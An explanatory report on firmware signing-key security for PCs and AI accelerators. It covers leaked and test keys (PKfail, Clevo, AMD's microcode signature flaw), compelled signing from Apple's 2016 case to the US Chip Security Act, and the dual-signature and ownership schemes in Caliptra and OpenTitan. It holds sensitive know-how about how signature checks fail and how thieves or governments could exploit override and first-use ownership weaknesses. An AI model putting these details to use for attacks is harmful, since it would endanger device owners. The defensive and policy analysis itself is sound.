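Intel told Duo that PC makers generate their own Boot Guard keys. But Binarly found Intel and Supermicro devices that shared a key from an earlier leak, in 2022, and suspects that Intel sometimes generates keys for PC makers. If so, a PC maker's key could leak through someone else even if the PC maker protected its own copy perfectly.

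### PKfail, 2024: a test key in finished products

Most companies affected by PKfail sold products that still contained a supplier's test key, and had not lost a key of their own.

The key belongs to UEFI Secure Boot, which controls what a PC may run after its firmware starts, including the operating system. The Platform Key is the top key in Secure Boot. Its holder can change who may sign by adding or removing the keys that control two lists, one of software the PC may start and one of software it must refuse.

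American Megatrends (AMI) writes firmware that PC makers adapt for their own products. It included sample Platform Keys for testing and expected the makers to replace them. Some of the keys were named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". Binarly's *PKfail* (2024), published that July, reports 22 untrusted keys across almost 850 device models. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) quotes a count of 813 products. More than 10% of the firmware images in Binarly's collection used such a key. Those images date from May 2012 to June 2024.

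Binarly found the private half of only one of these test keys in public. Someone, allegedly an employee of a hardware manufacturer, had posted it on GitHub in a file with a four-character password. The 364 products that used the leaked key were in immediate danger. Binarly also distrusts the other test keys because AMI had shared them with many companies, so the security of products using them depended on every recipient having kept them secret.

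The industry had plenty of warning, as researchers had documented the problem in 2016 and PC users had asked online why their machines had keys marked "DO NOT TRUST". The number of affected firmware images fell from 2017 to 2020 and then rose again. No automatic safeguard stopped makers from shipping test keys, according to *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), a note from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws. AMI replied that it provides those keys for development, not production. Phoenix, a competitor, said all independent firmware vendors had at some time had a partner who failed to replace the test keys.

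PKfail is easier to repair than the MSI leak because the Platform Key is stored in rewritable memory. Microsoft and its partners released a tool to replace the key, and Supermicro told CERT/CC that its latest firmware no longer had the problem. Intel said it no longer supported the products on Binarly's list, so their owners may have to replace the key themselves.

Binarly also set up a free service that checked firmware people uploaded. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports untrusted keys in 791 of 10,095 images, or just under 8%. (Pagani gives 8.5% because he divides by the number of safe images.) The keys turned up in medical devices, cash machines and voting machines as well as PCs. By May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices among those released that year, so makers seem to have stopped shipping the test keys.

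### More keys in 2025

Private keys have continued to leak. In March 2025, Thierry Laurion told Binarly that a firmware update package from the laptop manufacturer Clevo contained Boot Guard private keys, according to slides from UEFI DevCon (2025). Binarly's *BRLY-2025-002* (2025) confirms that the keys were inside a program in the package. Nobody had to break into Clevo to get them. Matrosov and Pagani found 15 firmware images for devices from another company, Gigabyte, that used the same keys.

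Matrosov and Pagani also looked again at a test key that signs firmware for the remote-management controller in some Supermicro servers. Its certificate, too, is labelled "DO NOT TRUST". Supermicro had rejected their earlier report, arguing that the key had not leaked and that the company protected it about as well as a production key. Matrosov and Pagani accept that the key has not leaked but doubt that it is protected as well. In May 2025 the key was still in Supermicro's latest firmware for those servers.

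### What a thief still needs

A thief with a vendor's signing key can get malicious firmware past a device's signature check, but still has to deliver it. The thief could break into the vendor's download site, trick owners into installing a fake update, or take over individual machines first. Schneier on Security's *Micro-Star International Signing Key Stolen* (2023) notes that MSI lacked the automated patching that Dell and HP have. This made the stolen keys harder to revoke, but also left no automatic update channel for a thief to hijack.

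Kaspersky points out that an attacker needs administrator access and conspicuous update programs to install firmware signed with the MSI keys. An attack through PKfail also requires privileged access. An intruder with that access can already read files and install software, but with the key they can stay much longer. Malicious start-up firmware runs before the operating system, so it can survive a reinstallation or even a new hard drive.

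Someone who already runs a machine has no trouble getting firmware onto it. If Nvidia's GPU firmware key leaked, a dishonest cloud operator could install doctored firmware on its own servers, and an owner could remove a performance limit that Nvidia had added. A leaked accelerator key could therefore do more damage than a leaked PC key, because the people with the easiest access to the chips may be the ones the signature check is meant to restrain.

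### AMD, 2025: a weak check

The signature check can also fail. Microcode is a layer of instructions inside a processor that determines how it carries out a program's commands. AMD signs its microcode updates, and its processors are supposed to reject any others. In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD that they could make its processors accept microcode AMD had never signed, without stealing AMD's signing key.

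*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that the processor used an unsuitable function to hash microcode updates before checking their signatures. The function's security depended on a secret value that many processors shared, so extracting it from one would compromise all the others.

According to AMD, an attacker needs administrator rights to exploit the flaw. The operator of a cloud server has those rights, so the flaw threatened AMD's version of confidential computing. A restart removes malicious microcode, as Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug* (2025) explains, but the operator could load it again.

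AMD gave its customers a confidential fix in December 2024, and Google planned to announce the flaw in February 2025. In January the PC maker ASUS mentioned the fix in public update notes, which revealed the flaw early. The fix replaces the unsuitable function with a secure hash. A separate security processor installs the new check before the main processor can load any microcode. Customers can use attestation to confirm that a server has the fix.

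Many machines may still lack it, because it comes in start-up firmware that owners have to get from their computer's maker. Ubuntu's status page *EntrySign* (April 2026) explains that unpatched machines cannot load microcode in the new format. An updated operating system keeps them on the last compatible version, from October 2025, so they miss later microcode fixes.

### Would better custody have helped?

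| Incident | HSM | *k*-of-*n* quorum | Second independent key, checked by the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2022 | Probably | Only if no one stored the whole key | Yes, if Windows had required it |
| MSI, 2023 | Probably | Only if no one stored the whole key | Yes |
| PKfail, 2024 | Only if each maker had created its own key | Perhaps, if an approver had looked at the key | Yes, unless it was also a test key |
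| AMD, 2025 | No | No | Only if the device used a sound check for it |

MSI would have benefited most from a hardware security module (HSM). Intruders might still have used it to sign malicious firmware while inside the network, but would have lost that ability when MSI removed them. Instead, they copied keys that will work for as long as the devices do. Nvidia also had a simpler option, which was to destroy its signing keys once their certificates expired and it had no legitimate use for them.

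A quorum would have helped MSI only if nobody could use the key without it. If three managers had to approve each release but the key was an ordinary file on a server, the thieves could have copied the file and signed firmware without the managers' approval. With a threshold signature, they would have had to steal enough key shares to sign, from separate places.

The main failure in PKfail was that device makers never created their own Platform Keys. Requiring them to generate the key in an HSM would have exposed the omission. A second approver could also have stopped it by reading the key's name, though in a company where nobody looked at the key, a second signature might have been a formality. Adding a second key would not have helped if both parties had copied theirs from the same sample code.

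Requiring a second signature from another company would have given MSI's customers the most lasting protection. MSI could not replace its fused root key, but thieves who had it would still have needed the other company's signature to produce firmware that devices accepted. Once MSI's key was public, though, the other company could have used it to supply both signatures and approve firmware alone.

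## Government orders to a key holder: Apple in 2016 and the US chip bills of 2026

A government can order a company to sign firmware with the company's own key, which is called compelled signing. In the best-documented attempt, the US government asked a court in 2016 to make Apple write and sign software that would weaken the security of one iPhone. No comparable case about AI chips has become public. However, Congress is considering what chipmakers should have to build into exported chips, and at least one member wants chips that stop working without a licence.

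### The order to Apple

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5C that belonged to the county. It had a warrant and the county's consent to search the phone, but nobody knew the passcode. The phone's software imposed growing delays after wrong guesses and might erase the data after the tenth.

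On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help. The help had to achieve three things on that phone:

1. bypass or disable the automatic erasure
2. let the FBI submit guesses electronically, so that agents did not have to type them by hand
3. add no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware itself required.

Apple's hardware needed about 80 milliseconds to test each guess. Without the other obstacles, the FBI could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes, or all million six-digit codes in about 22 hours.

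The order also said Apple might do this by supplying a signed file that would load into the phone's temporary memory and leave the stored data unchanged. The file would contain the phone's unique identifier so that it would run only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone and the file on its own premises while the FBI sent passcode guesses remotely.

The FBI could not do this without Apple because the phone would start only software with Apple's signature. Prosecutors told the court that the FBI needed both Apple's source code and its signature to modify the phone's software. The 5C was an unusually easy target for anyone with the signature because its operating system enforced the limits on passcode guesses. Newer iPhones already had a separate security processor that handled part of that enforcement.

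### The arguments, and how the case ended

The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make the New York Telephone Company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. Courts applying that decision ask how closely the company is connected to the case, how heavy a burden the order places on it, and whether the investigation needs its help. Prosecutors argued that Apple was closely connected because it had written the phone's software and still controlled what the phone would run. They considered the work modest for such a large company.

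Apple asked the court on 25 February to withdraw the order. It argued that the telephone company had only used equipment it already had, whereas Apple would have to create software it thought too dangerous to exist. It estimated that creating the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It also argued that Congress had considered giving the government this power but had not done so, and that forcing programmers to write and sign code was compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

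The two sides also disagreed about whether the software would endanger other phones. The government argued, with good technical reason, that it would not, because changing the identifier in the file to match a second phone would invalidate Apple's signature. But Apple could make that change itself in minutes and sign the file again, and other prosecutors would ask it to. The Manhattan district attorney alone had about 175 locked iPhones. So the risk came less from a leaked file than from Apple having to sign new versions for every court that asked.

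A footnote in the government's brief of 10 March raised the possibility of Apple handing over its source code and signing key. Prosecutors said they had not demanded these because they thought Apple would like that even less than the existing order, but that it might save Apple's programmers some work. They cited Lavabit, an email company that a court had held in contempt over an order to give up its encryption key. With Apple's signing key, the FBI could have signed software for any iPhone without going back to Apple. Keeping the key in a hardware security module would make the handover harder, but a court could still order Apple to sign with it.

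The court never decided between these arguments. The day before a hearing on 22 March, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data, and Pym withdrew the order. In a drug case in Brooklyn, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein had refused a similar request on 29 February. The government challenged his decision but dropped the challenge in April, after someone supplied the passcode. No appeals court ruled in either case, so it remains unsettled whether the All Writs Act can compel a company to sign new software.

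While the order stood, Apple could sign alone, but refusing would have risked contempt of court. The public knew about the dispute because the government had filed it openly. If the court had sealed the papers and Apple had complied, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing a file that ran on a single phone.

### Google's passcode rule

With the Pixel 2, which went on sale in 2017, Google's signature was no longer enough to install firmware that could expose a user's data. The phone has a separate security chip that checks the user's passcode and guards the keys to the data. Google explained in a 2018 blog post that this chip accepts new firmware only after someone enters the correct passcode. Forcing an update without the passcode, for example to refurbish a returned phone, destroys the secrets that decrypt the data.

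If the FBI had found a locked phone of this kind, an order to sign weaker firmware for the security chip would have been useless, because installing the firmware without the passcode would have destroyed the data the FBI wanted. Google called the design "insider attack resistance". It also protects Google's employees, since there is less reason to threaten or bribe someone whose signature can't unlock the phone.

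The passcode rule lets the user veto new firmware without holding a signing key, but it would carry over only partly to AI chips. An accelerator could require its owner's consent to each update, which would stop a vendor from secretly weakening it. However, the threat of wiping the chip if an update is forced would deter hardly anyone, because an accelerator stores little that its owner could not reload from elsewhere, and someone who wanted to disable the chip would not mind wiping it. And if the government's purpose is to restrain the owner, the owner will withhold consent.

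### China's questions and Nvidia's denial

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, its chip for the Chinese market, had backdoors. A reader's comment under Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes the claim behind the summons, that US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". Another reader asked how a GPU inside a server could receive a shutdown command when it does not handle networking. The driver could pass the command on, or the firmware could stop the chip on a set date unless it received a renewal.

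Nvidia published its denial within a week. The company rejected backdoors in general and compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It accepted features such as remote wiping of a lost phone, because the user chooses and controls them. It also cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government design that gave the authorities a way to decrypt calls and turned out to have security flaws.

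The denial may well be accurate. In the newspaper column *'Kill switch'*, Sharma (2026) is alarmed about the subject but finds no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it disabled customers' chips over an export violation. But Nvidia could still sign different firmware later, willingly or under orders.

Meanwhile Nvidia was developing location-tracking software that customers would install themselves. TRT World reported in December 2025 that the software used the GPU's confidential-computing functions and measured how long messages took to travel between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a message and its reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the GPU can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip look more distant by delaying the reply, but can make it look closer only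 if something nearer to the server can reply in its place.

Nvidia calls the product Fleet Intelligence. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Nvidia confirmed that the software could show which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could help against smuggling. Smugglers would be unlikely to install it voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require customers outside the US that rent out AI computing power ("neoclouds") to use it. The obligation seems to be contractual, so a customer who removes the software breaks an agreement with Nvidia, whereas a check in the signed firmware would be harder to remove.

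### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, has become less specific over time. The Senate text of May 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips it covers. In June 2026, Huizenga, one of the bill's sponsors, offered a later version as an amendment to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the department a year and a wider choice of methods.

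Under the June text, every covered AI chip that leaves the US needs a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it. The mechanism can be a message exchange with a trusted server, as in Nvidia's software, a periodic inspection of the data centre, or a statement from a US-headquartered company that it still has all its chips. The Commerce Department may also accept other methods. The text does not apply to chips inside the United States, and it does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical hardware changes.

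Under the June text, the department's final rule "may include" a duty to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering. This is also looser than news accounts suggest. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a duty on chipmakers to track their chips and notify the government of suspected diversion.

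Under the bill, the department would assess stronger measures within two years, and then annually for three more. It would study ways to prevent tampering and "unauthorized use" of chips, including what they would cost, how they might slow the chips down and whether they would introduce new vulnerabilities. It could then require the improvements it judged appropriate.

The June text of the bill would not order a kill switch, but it would probably not stop the department from requiring one under another law. It contains only a rule of interpretation, that nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch or anything else that may hinder a chip's functions. The section also does not limit the department's other enforcement powers under export law. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a draft that went further and prohibited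 any feature that could disable a chip without due process.

If the department chose a method that ran in firmware, Nvidia would have to sign firmware that it might not otherwise have written. This would be a milder form of compelled signing than Apple faced. The duty would come from a published rule, after public comment, and would apply to exported chips in general, so customers would know about it before buying, unlike a secret order to sign one file for one customer.

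The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that required location verification would create vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course verify location, but Infobae notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

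Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, argues by contrast in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill is too weak. Periodic inspections may give a smuggler time to move chips before the inspectors arrive, and the deadlines are long. The point about inspections seems right, although the department could make them unannounced.

### Whether the bill will pass

The bill had not become law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March, and by July *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, had relayed a report that the Senate would include it in its version of the annual defence bill. On 4 December, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that the last lawmaker who needed to agree had approved including it in the final defence bill, with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every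 year for half a century.

A scandal at Nvidia caused much of the late rush. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer accused of smuggling chips. He returned 11 days later, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The scandal increased support in Congress for a bill that was already advancing, but it has nothing to do with how Nvidia protects its signing keys.

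### Foster's plan for licences

The Chip Security Act could reveal that a chip had gone missing, but it would not let anyone switch the chip off. Foster wants a second law that would go further. He told Reuters in May 2025 that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence, and in November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter proposal the following year. Infobae says chips would have to verify a licence before connecting, whereas ynet says they would need a valid licence to run at all. There is no published text to show which account is correct.

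Such a licence would presumably be a short signed message that named a chip and an end date. The chip would check the signature, as it does for firmware, and refuse to work after that date without a new licence. Someone would need to hold the licence-signing key, and the reports do not say who. If Nvidia held it, the government would have to order the company to withhold renewals, whereas the Commerce Department could withhold them itself if it held the key.

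In both cases, though, the chip's firmware would check the licence, and Nvidia signs the firmware. Nvidia could release a version that ignored licences or accepted a different key, unless the hardware enforced the rule. A licensing authority with no say over firmware would depend on the vendor's continued cooperation, and the vendor might face orders from several governments about whose chip licences to renew.

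### When a second signer resists an order

A second approver inside the company gives no protection against compelled signing, because the order binds the company as a whole.

Requiring a signature from a second company in the same country adds a little protection against government orders. The government has to obtain two orders, and either company can contest its own. In a case like Apple's, the second company could argue that it was too remote from the investigation because it had not written the software. The orders would also be harder to keep secret, since more people would know about them. But if the courts decide that such orders are lawful, both companies will have to sign.

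A signer abroad can resist more firmly, provided that it has no offices, assets or important customers in the country that wants the signature. Few large technology companies are free of such ties. In early 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple, a US company, to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and Apple stopped offering that encryption to new users in Britain. A small foundation with no such ties might resist better than a multinational, although its own government could still pressure it.

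The number of signers one government can compel also matters. Suppose a chip requires signatures from *k* of *n* signers and a government can compel *c* of them. The government can force approval if *c* is at least *k*, and it can block approval if *c* is at least *n* − *k* + 1.

| Signatures required | Where the signers are | Can one government force a signature? | Can one government block one? |
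|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | Both in the US | Yes | Yes |
| 2 of 2 | US and Japan | No | Yes, either |
| 2 of 3 | Two in the US, one in Japan | Yes, the US | Yes, the US |
| 2 of 3 | Three different countries | No | No |
| 3 of 5 | Two in the US, two in Japan, one in Switzerland | No | No |

The table assumes that governments act separately and that any signer can propose an update. Allies may well coordinate their orders, however, and in practice only the vendor can write firmware for its chips. The vendor's government can therefore always prevent new versions by ordering the vendor to stop work. Foreign signers can block a forced update but can't produce a security fix that the vendor is forbidden to write.

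Even a well-designed quorum protects only chips that already exist. A legislature can require a different list of signers for the next generation, or make that a condition of an export licence. If the vendor published the new list, buyers could at least decide whether to accept it.

### The case for letting governments act

Treating every government order as an attack would be odd. In San Bernardino, the FBI had a warrant, the phone's owner had agreed to the search, and the only person whose privacy was directly at stake had committed a mass murder. A company that puts its products beyond the reach of any court has made a public safety decision that nobody elected it to make. The same argument applies to AI chips. US prosecutors have charged smuggling rings with trying to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors to China, and under the current bill a stolen or smuggled chip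 would keep working even after the authorities had located it.

A quorum can block legitimate orders as effectively as abusive ones, since the chip cannot distinguish between them. If a signer in another country must agree before the US can disable a smuggled chip, that country's government may refuse for its own reasons.

The strongest reply is that a government could have an openly declared role, such as providing one of several signatures, with published rules about what it may approve or block. This would let lawful authorities act without letting them or anyone else change a chip secretly and alone. Governments that value secrecy or speed would find it unsatisfactory, and some customers would refuse to buy a chip if any foreign government had such a role. But those customers already depend on a vendor that a government may be able to compel, and they would probably not find out if it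 did.

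## Caliptra: firmware signed by both the vendor and the owner

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project within the Open Compute Project (OCP), where data-centre operators and their suppliers share hardware designs. The CHIPS Alliance, part of the Linux Foundation, now publishes the source code. Once a chip's owner has installed a key, Caliptra runs only firmware that both the vendor and the owner have signed, so neither can change that firmware alone.

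The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* architecture specification is meant for almost any chip in a data centre. It prioritises main processors, and also covers GPUs, other accelerators, network cards and storage drives. Chipmakers are supposed to use the published code unchanged.

It is harder to establish which AI accelerators contain Caliptra. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin et al., 2026), a study of security flaws in designs of this kind, lists Caliptra among the open roots of trust that now ship in production, but doesn't name an accelerator that has it. The public accounts of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs describe Nvidia's own security processor and mention no owner's signature. A company can help found the project without using the design in a particular product, so a buyer would have to ask about each chip.

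### How the chip checks a firmware package

A Caliptra firmware package begins with public keys and signatures, followed by a short header, a table of contents and two firmware images. The vendor and the owner sign only the header. Their signatures also protect the images because the header contains a hash of the table of contents, which contains a hash of each image. If even one bit of an image changed, its hash would no longer match the one in the table of contents.

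According to the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification, the boot ROM makes these checks:

1. It hashes the package's list of vendor keys and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses.
2. It confirms that the vendor keys used for this package are on the list and that no fuse marks them as revoked.
3. It hashes the owner's public keys and compares the result with the owner hash that the chip supplies.
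4. It verifies two vendor signatures on the header, and then two owner signatures.
5. It checks the table of contents against the header, and compares the firmware's security version with the minimum in the fuses.
6. It hashes both images and compares the results with the table of contents.

A failure at any step rejects the whole package. (One fuse can turn off the minimum-version check, and the chip's attestation records whether it has.)

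A vendor with this design would cope better with a stolen key than MSI did. The list has room for four elliptic-curve keys, and the vendor can revoke a stolen one by burning a fuse and then sign with the next. However, the fused hash covers the whole list, so the vendor cannot add a fifth key later. It would need a spare fuse slot for a new list.

Caliptra can also replace its main firmware without a full restart. The ROM then requires the same vendor and owner keys as at the last full start, so no one can substitute a different owner while the chip is running.

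### Two algorithms, one vendor

Each party signs twice, with different algorithms, in case someone breaks one of them. The first signature is 96 bytes and uses elliptic curves. Engineers have long experience with this kind of signature, but a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge it. The second uses a post-quantum algorithm, which should withstand such a computer. A fuse setting selects either ML-DSA, whose signatures are 4,627 bytes, or LMS, whose signatures are 1,620 bytes.

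LMS relies only on hash functions, but each key can sign only a limited number of times. Every signature uses up one leaf of a tree of hashes and includes the path from that leaf to the root. In Caliptra's format, the path is 360 bytes long and each hash is 24 bytes, so the tree has 360 / 24 = 15 levels and the key can sign 2^15 = 32,768 times, which is plenty for firmware releases. The signer has to keep a reliable count because using a leaf twice can let an attacker forge signatures.

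An attacker without the vendor's signing keys would have to break both algorithms to forge its approval. But the vendor normally holds both keys, so the second algorithm does not restrain its managers or a court that gives them orders.

A vendor could give one of the two keys to another organisation. The ROM would then require both organisations to sign for the vendor's part of the approval, with no change to the chip. The arrangement would be fragile, because the organisation with the elliptic-curve key would lose its veto if someone broke that algorithm. The owner also could not tell from the chip who held which key. Dividing the post-quantum key among several holders is much harder than dividing an elliptic-curve key.

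### Whose key counts as the owner's

The architecture specification requires an owner's signature on all Caliptra firmware, but by default this requirement provides no protection. Unless the surrounding chip supplies a hash of the owner's key, Caliptra takes that key from the firmware package. The vendor could generate a key, include it in the package as the owner's key and sign with it.

Attestation would reveal this to someone who checked. The chip's certificates include a hash of the owner key it used, and its measurements record whether the owner's hash came from fuses.

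A chipmaker can provide fuses for a hash of the owner's list of keys, which makes the owner's signature mandatory for the life of the chip. The owner can switch between the keys on the list, but the chip becomes difficult to resell.

The OCP's Device Ownership Transfer specification, by Hillier and Zhang of Nvidia, offers a reversible alternative. The owner has two keys. The *code key* approves firmware, and the *lock key* controls whether anyone can remove or replace the code key. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes how Caliptra implements this:

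1. **Install.** The server's management controller, a small separate computer that looks after the hardware, sends the owner's public keys to a chip that has no owner. The chip stores them in temporary memory and restarts. Firmware now needs the owner's signature, but switching off the power erases the keys.
2. **Lock.** The owner signs a lock command with the lock key. The chip writes a record of both public keys to flash memory and burns a fuse, and the keys now survive a loss of power.
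3. **Unlock.** The chip issues a challenge, and the owner signs it with the lock key. The chip burns another fuse and erases the record. After the next power cycle it has no owner, and a new one can start again at step 1.

The chip does not check who installs the first key. Hillier and Zhang call this "trust on first use", and chose it because authorising every handover between a vendor and successive owners would be too cumbersome for companies with huge numbers of chips. A thief who intercepts a shipment can therefore lock the chips with his own key. He could not run his own firmware without the vendor's signature, but he could make the chips useless to the buyer.

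The fuses stop anyone from restoring an earlier owner. Let *n* be the number of fuses burned. An owner has locked the chip only when *n* is odd. The chip authenticates the owner's record with a secret *K*(*m*), which it derives from its own unique secret and a number *m*. Suppose *n* = 0. The lock command authenticates the record with *K*(1) and burns a fuse, so *n* = 1, and the chip recomputes *K*(1) at every start to check the record. Unlocking burns another fuse, so *n* = 2, and the next owner's record uses *K*(3). A copy of the first record no longer works, so the flash memory doesn't have to be secure.

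Each cycle of locking and unlocking uses two fuses, so a chip with 128 of them could go through 64 cycles. (The CHIPS Alliance document says about 128, which contradicts its own rule of one fuse per change.)

An owner who doesn't want to sign firmware can install the lock key alone. The vendor's signature is then enough, as on an ordinary chip, but nobody else can claim ownership.

| State of the chip | Must the owner sign? | Who can change this? |
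|---|---|---|
| No owner key | No, any key in the owner's place will do | Whoever installs a key first |
| Owner's hash in permanent fuses | Yes | Nobody |
| Key installed but not locked | Yes, until the power goes off | Anyone who can switch off the power |
| Key locked | Yes | The owner, or the vendor through an override |
| Lock key only ("disabled") | No | The owner, or the vendor through an override |
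| Owner's record damaged | The chip accepts only recovery commands | Anyone with a backup of the record, or the vendor through an override |

Caliptra has two operating modes, passive and subsystem, which differ in how much other firmware Caliptra controls. In both modes, Caliptra's own firmware must have the owner's signature if the surrounding chip supplies the owner's hash.

### The vendor's override

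Owners will sometimes lose their lock keys or send locked chips back for repair. Hillier and Zhang therefore give the vendor an override that returns a chip to its unowned state without the owner's permission. The chip issues a random challenge, and the vendor signs it with a recovery key whose matching public key is built into the chip.

The override gives the vendor back some of the control that the owner's key took away. It works on one chip at a time and requires communicating with that chip, so a vendor could not use it to remove every customer's key over the internet. But a government that had seized a server and could give orders to the chip's vendor could remove the owner's key and then have the vendor sign new firmware. In Caliptra's reference version, the override works only when the owner's record is damaged or missing. This restriction offers little protection against someone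 who has the server, because the record is in ordinary flash memory, which they could erase or corrupt.

The specification allows, but does not require, vendors to let an owner disable the override when installing the lock key. In Caliptra's version, a chip that leaves the factory with no recovery key in its fuses has no override. An owner who gives up the override and then loses the lock key cannot replace the code key already on the chip.

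The table below gives the outcomes on a chip whose owner has locked a key, and on one with no owner.

| Event | Owner's key locked | No owner key |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor signs alone | The chip rejects the firmware | The chip accepts it if the vendor also fills the owner's place |
| Owner signs alone | The chip rejects it | The chip rejects it |
| Both sign | The chip accepts it, if the version is recent enough | The same |
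| Vendor loses one key | The vendor signs with a spare from its list | The same |
| Vendor loses all its keys | No new firmware, but the chip keeps running | The same |
| Thief steals the vendor's keys | The thief still needs the owner's signature | The thief can sign firmware until the vendor revokes the keys |
| Owner loses the code key | The owner installs a new one with the lock key | Does not arise |
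| Owner loses both keys | No new firmware unless the vendor overrides the lock | Does not arise |

With a locked key, neither the vendor nor the owner can approve firmware alone, and either can block an update, although the owner cannot make the vendor write a better one. A thief with only the owner's code key could not get their own firmware accepted, but could approve a version that the vendor had signed and the owner had rejected.

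Hillier and Zhang also treat the minimum firmware version as belonging to the owner, who sets it when installing a key. It returns to the vendor's baseline when ownership changes, so an owner can rule out old versions without imposing that choice on the next owner.

### OpenTitan divides control by layer

OpenTitan is another open root of trust. Its best-known version is a separate security chip, which ships in Chromebooks according to MacDonald and colleagues. The chip's boot ROM accepts first-stage firmware that the chip's creator has signed, and that firmware accepts the next stage only if the owner has signed it.

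In Caliptra, both parties sign the same package, and either can block it. In OpenTitan, the owner can write and run its own firmware without asking the chip's creator. But the first stage contains the code that enforces ownership, and the ROM checks only the creator's signature on it. The creator could therefore sign a new first stage without the owner, though someone would still have to install it on the chip.

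OpenTitan's draft document on ownership transfer aims to let owners pass chips on "without assistance (or interference) from the manufacturer". The current owner can unlock a chip for anyone, or only for a buyer whose public key it specifies. Specifying the buyer prevents a thief from claiming the chip in transit, which is a risk under the OCP scheme. The new owner tests its firmware before completing the transfer. If that firmware fails its check, the chip starts the previous version.

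The draft also divides the keys' roles more finely than OCP does. One key signs the owner's settings, a second unlocks the chip, a third completes a change, and others sign ordinary firmware. The owner can keep the most important key offline and require several people to approve its use. It can also limit the unlock key to changes that keep the same owner, so that a thief with that key cannot transfer the chip to a new owner. A chip that has no owner and cannot accept a new one still needs repair by the "SKU creator", the party responsible for that version of the product.

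### How much the owner really controls

Hillier and Zhang define the owner as whoever has bought the device, and a company that builds it into a server may count as an owner too. For most accelerators in the cloud, the owner is the cloud company. An AI developer that rents them can share control of signing only if the cloud company allows it. The specification suggests letting the tenant hold the code key while the cloud company keeps the lock key so that it can reclaim the machine. If the vendor, the cloud company and the tenant were all to sign the same firmware, the chip would need a third layer of signatures, which version 1.0 of the specification leaves out.

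The owner may also approve whatever the vendor sends without inspecting it, which is blind signing. Caliptra's own firmware is easier than usual to inspect independently because the source code is public and each package records which version of the source produced each image. With a reproducible build, a cloud company could check the firmware against that source, but it could not do this for an accelerator's other firmware if the vendor kept that source secret.

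The biggest limitation is that the owner's signature may cover only a small part of the chip's firmware. In passive mode, Caliptra checks signatures only on its own firmware. The rest of the chip boots under the vendor's rules, and each boot stage gives Caliptra a hash of the next stage to include in attestation. An accelerator could therefore require the owner's signature on its Caliptra firmware but not on the firmware that sets the speed of its calculations. The owner could detect but not block a change to that firmware.

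In subsystem mode, added in version 2, Caliptra first checks its own firmware, then checks a signed manifest for the rest of the chip and uses that manifest to authorise the firmware of a control processor and other components. This could extend the owner's veto to the firmware that matters most in an accelerator, but only if the manifest needs the owner's signature as well as the vendor's.

Even for Caliptra's own firmware, the owner depends on vendor-designed parts of the chip, because Caliptra relies on the surrounding chip to supply the correct owner's hash. In subsystem mode, the chipmaker can also decide whether the code that burns the ownership fuses goes in ROM or in updatable firmware. If the code is updatable, a later update could change how ownership works, so an owner who has locked a key should insist on approving that code too.

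Debugging uses a separate key. In subsystem mode, someone with this key can sign a challenge from a particular chip and let engineers control its processor directly, without new signed firmware. Caliptra then clears its secrets and replaces the chip's unique secret with a publicly known value, so the chip can no longer pass as a normal one in attestation. This protects data and makes the intrusion visible, but the owner should still find out who holds the key.

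### Flaws in the code that enforces the rules

Requiring two signatures does little good if a bug lets someone bypass the check. In November 2026, MacDonald and colleagues described a search for security flaws in Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT (an open firmware project for a server's root of trust). Their tool, Mjolnir, uses AI agents, which are language models that can search code and run tests.

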